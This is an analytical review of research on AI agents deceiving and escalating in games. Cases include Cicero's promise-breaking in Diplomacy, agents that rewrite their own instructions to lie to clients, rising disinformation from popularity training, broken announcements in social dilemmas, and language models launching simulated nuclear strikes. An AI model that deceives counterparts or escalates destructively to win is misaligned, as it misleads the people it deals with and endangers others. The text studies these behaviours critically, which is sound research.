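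A failed bluff in poker only moves chips from one player to another. Bluffs about intentions are more dangerous in Chicken, because each driver's best move depends on what the other is about to do. Suppose a driver always announces that they will hold, but only sometimes means it. With the payoffs in the original table, the rival does best to yield as long as more than one announcement in eight is sincere. If fewer are, the rival does better to ignore the threat and hold, and will crash whenever the driver meant it. A false promise to yield is even worse, because a rival who believes it does best to hold, and the two crash.

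### Feigned interest in Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* gave an early example of a bluff about information. The researchers trained a small network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then rewarded it for its own points in practice games against a fixed copy of the imitator. One version also planned ahead by generating ten candidates for each message, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each candidate, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

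In one dialogue, this version valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at 0. It opened by asking for everything except the ball, including four books. It then gave up the books, kept the hats and scored the full 10 points. The person on the other side also bluffed, rejecting the first offer by saying the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

The researchers report numerous cases of feigned interest but no count, and no comparison with the imitator. The planning may also have contributed, since it searched for high-scoring messages whether or not they were honest. Tougher bargaining in general worked much better against the practice partner than against people:

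| | Score against imitator | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Trained on own payoff | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Trained, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn agent. The agent's practice partner was less likely to walk away, so training gave the agent too little reason to back down.

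### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy with people and negotiated in ordinary English. Meta wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. The company trained it on human messages selected for truthfulness, and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

Park and colleagues searched Cicero's game transcripts and found lies anyway. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

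A broken agreement isn't always a lie, because an agent can make a promise in good faith and then find a better move. Park and colleagues point out that this can't explain the North Sea case, where the plan to attack came before the promise. The excuse about the girlfriend could be an imitation of how people chat. A handful of transcripts is enough to show that Meta's precautions sometimes failed, but not how often, or whether Cicero won because of its lies.

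*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes two dozen games between Cicero and people, who marked the messages they thought were lies. Cicero won nearly every game, yet it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful kind of real message gained a player only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's advantage therefore seems to have come from its tactics, although people might be easier to mislead than copies of Cicero.

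### Competing for customers and voters

To show that a reward for winning causes deception, researchers would need evidence that a model's lies helped it win. They would also need to train a second model as a control, in the same way but with a penalty for false statements. None of the more recent experiments has this control.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, one Qwen3 and one Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different customers, voters or users, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts throughout.

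The most striking result is that the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a relative increase of 188.6%. The table gives the results for the variant that learned from comments. "Flagged" means that GPT-4o found a deceptive sales practice or, in speeches and posts, a figure that was not in the source.

| | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
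|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The flagged falsehoods are too rare to explain the gains. In Llama's sales pitches, their rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra falsehood had turned an even contest into a certain win, the win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggerations too vague for GPT-4o to flag. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

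People also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that people were responding to false claims. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of with short biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. The falsehoods look more like a side effect of training for popularity than a tactic that wins votes.

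### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete for contracts. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' messages, and an auditor, who compared each message with the bidder's true costs and abilities.

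After one session, an agent reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions. The underlying model didn't change, so this was not training in the usual sense. When GPT-5 had no explicit permission to lie, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its messages containing a lie rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models showed the same pattern.

But GPT-5 had already lied in 94% of its sessions when it was winning almost nothing, so lying alone was not enough to win. Win rates also started unusually low. Before the agents revised their instructions, the two bidders' rates added up to at most 16%, which suggests that the client usually chose neither. The agents may mainly have learned to make an offer the client would accept, but in a contest like the one for the online shop, such an offer has to include a lie.

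In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie when revising their strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every session, but about 40% of messages still contained a lie, and Gemini made more false claims per session than it did without guidance. The agents' basic instructions still allowed them to misrepresent themselves, so this was not an honest comparison group, and its results don't show that honesty can win.

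Strategies from agents that had been encouraged to deceive also worked better in new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contest there with these strategies, whereas Qwen won only 67% after being told not to lie. This is the experiment's best evidence that deception helps agents win when the client can't check anything. One revision after a single session can't establish that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is what *Evolving Deception* calls it.

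### Games that require deception

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to win games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves. In that game, two werewolves pose as villagers and kill someone each night. By day, all the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to execute one player. The model first learned to imitate the winning moves of stronger models, then trained by reinforcement learning against Google's Gemma 3. Its reward in this second stage depended on whether its team won, with a small penalty for unreadable moves.

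The researchers tested the trained model on three games from training and three new ones, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the speeches. The table shows how the trained model behaved on the hidden side.

| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States something it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
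| Wins against Gemma 3 | 46% | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| Wins against an unfamiliar model | 27% | 38% | 38% | 36% |

The model told fewer outright lies but made more false accusations. Other players can check a claim about an earlier vote against the game's record, but they can't easily disprove a suspicion. The count of false statements leaves out one game, Undercover, in which hidden players often copied the other side's descriptions to blend in.

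Reinforcement learning raised the hidden side's win rate against Gemma 3 but not against the unfamiliar model, so the deception seems to have been specific to one opponent. Between updates 180 and 240, false accusations became more common while wins against Gemma 3 fell, though the trained model had also started to make basic mistakes in the new games. The skills it learned on the other side, such as coordinating votes against a suspect, carried over to the unfamiliar opponent.

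The habit of avoiding outright lies also carried over to AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of dialogues after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, but concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful responses didn't change significantly. Obvious falsehoods can also fall in games without hidden roles, since GPT-3.5 sent false messages less often when it trained on its own payoff in Deal or No Deal. Such a fall is a poor measure of honesty, because an agent can mislead without stating anything false.

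In these games, the hidden player's role requires deception. The experiment therefore shows how rewarding wins affects deception when the role requires it. It doesn't show whether the same reward would lead agents to deceive in a negotiation they could win honestly.

### Promises that nobody keeps

Language models also break promises without any training to win. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a group and told each to maximise its own payoff over ten rounds. Each round, the agents privately planned a move, publicly announced one and then chose what to do. They also rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and saw their own ratings when planning the next round.

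The agents broke their word much more often in some games than in others. In the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally, copies of GPT-5.2 acted against their announcements 97% of the time. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, they did so 15% of the time, and copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. The prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have encouraged this.

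The Volunteer's Dilemma comes closest to Chicken. A volunteer gets 0, and everyone else gets 1 as long as somebody volunteers. If nobody does, all five players lose 5, the equivalent of a collision in Chicken. In the first round, copies of Llama 4 Maverick averaged exactly −5, so nobody volunteered in any of the 20 groups. Yet 98% of the agents acted against their announcements, which means that almost all of them had promised to volunteer. No one had trained these agents on the game. Models acting as national leaders in simulated crises show similar gaps between signals and actions.

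Breaking promises did not reliably lead to high payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of Llama said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each, almost the 3 they would have earned with full cooperation. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke their word about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned 2 each.

However, agents could exploit a trusting partner. One Llama agent in a group with four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would do the same, but the others then ordered the expensive one. This depended on the group, since two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than their partners.

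### When lying stops paying

Suppose two agents play repeated rounds and each earn 3 points per round while both are honest. A liar earns 5 points in the round of the lie but, if the partner discovers it, only 1 point in every later round. The liar therefore gains 2 points now and, if discovered, loses 2 points in each remaining round. Lying lowers the liar's expected total if the chance of discovery multiplied by the number of remaining rounds is greater than 1. With nine rounds left, a 12% chance of discovery is enough. In the last round, the liar gains 2 points even if discovery is certain, because there are no later rounds in which to lose points.

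In the sales and bidding experiments, customers had no way to check the facts and no later rounds in which to punish a lie. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. In Diplomacy, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of Cicero to detect proposals that are probably deceptive. But checking has limits, because an agent can switch to claims that nobody can verify, as in the hidden-role games.

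Repeated play had mixed results in Shi and colleagues' experiment. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, copies of GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 as its agents began to cooperate. GPT-5.2's ended at 5.03, almost exactly what players earn when nobody contributes, so its agents were mostly announcing truthfully that they would contribute nothing. Copies of Llama still broke 90% of their announcements at the end.

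Remembering past lies isn't enough to deter new ones either. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of GPT-5.2 gave one another trust ratings close to the minimum but still broke their word in at least 90% of cases. Everyone was already ordering the expensive dish, so lying couldn't make the others any less cooperative.

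## Why do agents that settle with their copies fail with strangers?

Two agents can fail to agree because they have learned different ideas of what is fair, even when neither lies, threatens or asks for more than a fair share. Self-play hides this problem, because an agent and its copy learn the same idea together. It appears in cross-play, when researchers pair agents that trained separately.

### Two fair ways to share

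In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose a concert without consulting each other, and they gain something only if they choose the same one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a lopsided version:

| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

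Bach gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky gives equal shares. A reasonable developer could train an agent to aim for either. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so two agents that settle on one have no reason to change. But if the first player's agent maximises the total and the second player's agent equalises the shares, the first goes to Bach, the second to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

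Each agent holds out for the concert its owner prefers, which looks like selfishness, but both would also get 0 if each were generous. If they swapped standards, the first agent would choose Stravinsky for the sake of equality, although its owner would gain more from Bach, and the second would choose Bach for the sake of the total, although its owner would gain more from Stravinsky.

A third answer that looks fair is to alternate between the concerts, which gives the players an average of 3 and 1.5 and maximises the product of their gains. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for one concert and 2, 3 for the other, the players could toss a coin, which would be fair by any impartial standard. The lopsided game has no such neutral solution. Kokotajlo's two AI systems clashed over fairness in a similar way, but they had bound themselves to their demands, whereas here ordinary training is enough to cause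 the clash.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained 40 pairs of agents on a repeated version of this game in an earlier working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. They used LOLA, the opponent-shaping method whose agents crashed into each other in Chicken. Nearly every pair settled close to one of the three answers: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or taking turns. The researchers had not specified which one LOLA should prefer. When they paired agents from different runs, the average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 to 1.30 and 0.70, halving the total. Agents from different runs did cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome every impartial standard favours.

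A second method let the researchers choose the standard. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised some measure of the two players' joint welfare, and a punishment policy for use when its partner defected. These were the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky:

| Standards | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
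| One of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Separate training did little harm as long as the agents shared a standard. When they didn't, they failed throughout games of 100 rounds.

Stastny and colleagues also built a more complicated game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Both agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, which benefits one more than the other. Each "disagreement coin" is available only to the agent of the same colour. The pair earns the largest total by always collecting cooperation coins, but an agent that cares about inequality will sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin.

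Stastny and colleagues scored pairs of agents on a scale from 0, complete failure, to 1, the best possible result by either standard. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that avoided inequality scored 0.95. When the first player maximised the total and the second avoided inequality, they scored 0.12, but when they swapped standards, they scored 0.92.

This is likely because only one of these mixed pairs had anything to disagree about. A disadvantaged agent that cares about inequality takes extra coins as compensation, and its partner treats this as defection and punishes it. An advantaged agent that cares about inequality would let its partner take extra coins, but its partner never tries to. Different standards of fairness therefore do not always lead to failure, but they can cause an agent to mistake a fair-minded partner for a defector.

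### Being flexible and being exploited

The researchers' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which gives the agent a list of acceptable standards instead of just one. If the partner seems to be following a different standard from the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed standards. In the coin game, the failing pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player accepted both standards, and to 0.91 when the first player did.

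The working draft illustrates a drawback of flexibility with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent announces the standards it will accept. If the lists overlap, the agents follow a standard chosen at random from the overlap, and otherwise they fail to coordinate. The table omits insisting on the standard that favours the other side.

| | Second accepts both | Second insists on equality |
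|---|---|---|
| **First accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First insists on the total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, with insisting in place of holding. In the mixed equilibrium, each side insists one time in three, and one negotiation in nine fails. Both developers now have a reason to build a stubborn agent, even though the problem began without any aggression.

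Flexibility is risky only when the players care which agreement they reach. In a game where both players get 1 for any match, accepting everything is always the best policy.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no agent design can remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the first agent plays its part in the Bach equilibrium and the second plays its part in the Stravinsky equilibrium. The first can't average more than 2, because its best reply to the second agent's policy is to choose Stravinsky, which earns it 2. By the same reasoning, the second can't average more than 1. To do better with a stranger, at least one agent must depart from equilibrium play, and a partner that insists on its own terms can then take advantage of it.

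### Diplomacy from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found cross-play failure in a far larger game. They used self-play, with no human games, to train an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages. On each turn, DORA considers a set of promising moves for every player, estimates the value of the positions they lead to, and computes an approximate equilibrium over those moves. It then trains its networks on the results.

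In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
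| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. DORA scored below an equal share against six SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs. The last two rows compare two DORAs that differed only in the random seed used for training. Each did badly as an outsider among copies of the other, so a gap between machine and human styles doesn't fully explain the problem.

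Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the way alliances work. Two players who attack a third must agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and their orders must match exactly. Either arrangement may be a stable equilibrium, but a player who expects one will fail among players who use the other. These failures may come more from mismatched habits than from disputes over how to divide the gains, but we can't tell which from the scores. Liao and colleagues' model had a simpler version of this problem in Deal or No Deal. It learned to report its share in a way that only its copies could match.

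Self-play doesn't always produce private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that separately trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with their training partners. Driving may leave less room for arbitrary conventions than forming alliances does.

### Why the two-player guarantee does not carry over

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent doesn't need to know which equilibrium its opponent has learned. Its half of any equilibrium guarantees it at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against every opponent. The opponent's half of any other equilibrium stops it from getting more. So the two halves form an equilibrium even if they come from separate training runs. But in Bach or Stravinsky, half of one equilibrium and half of the other give both players nothing.

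The scores in seven-player Diplomacy also add up to a constant, but the guarantee requires a single opponent, whose gain is exactly the agent's loss. With six opponents, an agent's score depends on who helps whom, and equilibrium play can't protect the agent from players who cooperate by rules it doesn't know.

Even with two players, the guarantee covers only an exact equilibrium. DORA had not reached one, since an agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to exploit it beat it about 90% of the time.

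### Staying close to human play

To play well with people, an agent could learn their conventions and keep to them while it improves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes Diplodocus, an agent that Meta trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play:

adjusted reward = game reward − c × D(π, τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, τ is a fixed model that imitates human players, and c sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the moves a that the agent plays. It is zero if the agent plays exactly like the human model, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy under this reward plays each move with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/c), where Q(a) is the move's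 expected score.

For example, suppose people choose one of two moves 90% of the time, but the other would earn 0.02 more of a win. With a penalty of c = 0.1, the agent plays the popular move 88% of the time. With c = 0.01 it plays that move 55% of the time, and with c = 0.0001 almost never. A strong penalty makes the agent usually play the popular move when the two are about equally good, but still lets it choose a much better move.

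In training, Diplodocus modelled the players as a mixture of types with different values of c. Some types stayed close to human play, and others gave more weight to the score. In the tournament, it used a very small c for its own moves after the first turn, so it could predict human habits in the other players without copying human mistakes.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

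| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty | 27% |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty | 26% |
| BRBot | 23% |
| DORA | 13% |

BRBot had learned the best reply to the human model. With 50 games per agent and standard errors of three or four points, the tournament shows a clear difference between Diplodocus and DORA, but not between Diplodocus and BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

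Starting from human games was not enough without the penalty. In a separate test against a pool of other agents, an agent that began as an imitator and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Meta later used the same kind of penalty in Cicero. But the method needs records of people playing the same game, and it can't settle questions of fairness on which those people disagree.

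### Do language models already share conventions?

Language models learn from human text, much of it the same across companies, so they might share conventions from the start. Copies of one model often succeed in games where the players only need to match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that copies trying to give the same answer succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. But when the goal was to give different answers, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, more often than people did.

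Different models coordinate less reliably than copies of the same model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that those from the same family coordinated better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one player used a light to signal whether it had seen a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. They could have revealed the animal for a guaranteed 5 points, but they gambled on the signal, which earned 10 points if they agreed on its meaning and lost 10 if they didn't.

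Newer models have largely overcome this when they can write and test their policies as code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write policies that would work with unfamiliar partners. In one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 when policies from separate runs played together. The score for a standard reinforcement-learning method fell from 7.5 to 1.6. However, the players in these games have identical interests, so no one has a reason to hold out for a different convention.

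When interests conflict, a shared habit can produce agreement at one player's expense. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 12 pairings of models in a game like Bach or Stravinsky, where the choices were opera and football. Eleven pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, which favoured the player in the first seat, whichever model sat there. Opera was also listed first, so the models may have preferred whichever option came first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version with the payoffs swapped, which can distinguish a preference for the first option from a tendency to favour the first player.

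Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested a full negotiation. Two models discussed how to share resources that each needed for private projects, then placed their orders separately. If their orders exceeded the supply, both got nothing. The table gives the pair's joint reward as a share of the best possible, first with strongly conflicting goals and then with fully compatible ones.

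| Pair | Strong conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 64% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 57% | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 85% |

Under strong conflict, every mixed pair did at least as well as either member did with a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict, which would fit the finding that copies struggle to make different choices. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini ordered too much in 11% of these rounds when paired together, compared with 30% for two copies of Sonnet and 23% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. But the mixed pair was no better at finding the best joint plan, reaching it in 34% of rounds, compared with 38% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

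The failures rarely involved intimidation. A model that labelled the conversations found threatening language in 2.4% of rounds, and abandoned agreements in 42% of the rounds where agents ordered too much. Some pairs also defaulted to equal quantities, and in about half of those rounds they missed a better joint plan. Equal division may be a convention that models share, but it can leave both sides with less than they could have had.

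Newer models bargain about as well with strangers as with their copies. As a seller in Tabacof and Joglekar's contract negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against a copy of itself and 0.513 against another model. Terra, a second frontier model, scored 0.503 and 0.504.

Shared training data is a plausible reason for this ease, but these experiments don't isolate it. Models may also settle because they are accommodating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they bargained conservatively and accepted most offers. Training for profit could make them less accommodating, as it did when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer and seller together. Researchers could test whether the models' shared conventions survive such training by training several copies of one model separately for profit, then having them negotiate with one another.

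## Why do language models escalate in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models tend to bargain cautiously over prices, but several have threatened or launched nuclear strikes when researchers cast them as national leaders. Nobody had trained these models to win a nuclear crisis, so a reward for winning one can't be the reason. Researchers have proposed three other explanations: the goals and rules of the simulations, the books and articles the models learned from, and the later training that turned them into assistants. The simulations also record who won, which indicates what an agent trained on them would learn.

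### What the scenarios asked for

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced a move and then privately chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

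The models had 30 possible moves, including eight concessions, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Conventional war went up to 100, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The models saw descriptions of the moves but not the numbers. The side that chose the higher-numbered move gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two numbers was wider. A lead of 5 points won the game. Otherwise, the game continued until a side surrendered, both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or time ran out.

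Payne notes that his code doesn't spell out an overall objective, but every scenario told the models what they stood to lose:

| Scenario | Deadline | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies will defect if you back down |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | The rising power will stay subordinate if it fails, and the declining one will face challenges everywhere |
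| Standoff | 12 turns | Failing to resolve the crisis will be a major strategic defeat |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever controls less territory at the end gets nothing |
| First strike | 15 turns | The side that hesitates faces annihilation |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat will destroy the government and end national independence |

In effect, the models had instructions to win. The scoring also resembled a reward for winning, because one side could gain territory only if the other lost it, and nuclear damage didn't count against the winner except by weakening its forces for later turns.

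### No concessions

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules ranked a concession below every other kind of move, so it lost territory unless the rival also conceded, and it brought nothing in return except lighter military losses.

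Nuclear weapons featured in almost every game, though commentators quote the figures differently. Payne correctly reports "95%" (20 of 21 games) for two measures, games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons and games with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. The game without tactical use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

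However, the second figure may overstate how often a side used a weapon. It includes every move numbered 450 or higher, and two of those, 850 and 950, are only threats of a strategic strike. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

These threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. They did so after 18% of moves numbered 450 or higher, although an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28). *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, applies the 25% to tactical strikes, but the study reports it for all nuclear-level moves. Without the rate after conventional moves for comparison, it is hard to tell whether nuclear moves made opponents more or less likely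 to back down.

### Was it brinkmanship?

The simulation included an element of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. There were 46 accidents across 18 games, and no model told its rival that a move had been an accident.

Two accidents led to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the simulation raised both to all-out war (1,000). Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, an accident is a disaster for both sides. But Payne describes Gemini as annihilated in both accidental wars, so the accidents seem to have helped GPT-5.2 win,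 and a disaster that counts as a victory for one side can't deter that side.

Brinkmanship in the full sense also involves easing off when the other side gives way. Payne found that the models pressed on more often than they stopped to consolidate their gains, so their behaviour looks more like escalation to gain territory than a controlled use of shared risk.

The models also misled each other. When Claude chose a low-level move, it matched its announcement 84% of the time, but when it chose a move between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This is the opposite of bluffing in Chicken, where a player threatens more than they mean to do. The rival saw each announcement only after the turn was over, so the announcement couldn't mislead the rival about that turn's move and could only build a reputation for Claude to exploit later.

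### Why restraint lost

The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins. "Average move" is the mean number on Payne's scale.

| | Wins, no deadline | Average move | Wins, deadline | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 187 | 2 of 6 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 78 | 6 of 8 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 183 | 3 of 8 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and made at least one move of 450 or higher in every game. Its median highest move per game rose from 175 to 900.

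This change makes sense if only winning counts. A side that is behind on the last turn will lose if it holds back, so any move that might win is better, however destructive. It would be more cautious if disaster were worse than giving way. With the payoffs in the original Chicken table (4 for winning, 1 for giving way and −6 for a disaster), the gamble is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. On the last turn of a resource race, GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited strike and won.

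The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines. The deadline scenarios included the two whose prompts contained a threat of annihilation or the end of the regime. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 still held back when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for them.

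Rewarding wins in this game would reinforce GPT-5.2's late strikes and Claude's steady escalation, and would discourage the restraint that lost GPT-5.2 all four of its open-ended games. Such training would not simply favour the most escalatory moves, because Gemini escalated about as much as Claude but lost eight of its twelve games, and all three models had similar average escalation in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 seems to have gained from surprise, because its rivals predicted that it would remain as restrained as it had been earlier in the game.

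A win reward would also ignore the main benefit of restraint. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon and finished almost level. The game between two copies of Claude turned nuclear by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. If the side with more territory counts as the winner, each game has one winner and one loser, so both produce the same rewards for training. As in Chicken with a win reward, two agents trained this way would have little reason to avoid mutual destruction.

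### Did the goals cause it?

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models may escalate because of the objectives a game gives them. They had AI players act for Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the players set their own agendas, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Then the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

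League and Dawson's set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players began without assigned goals, and they could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. If the players still described their own moves in the third version, a list of violent options isn't necessary for escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the contrast could also be due to chance.

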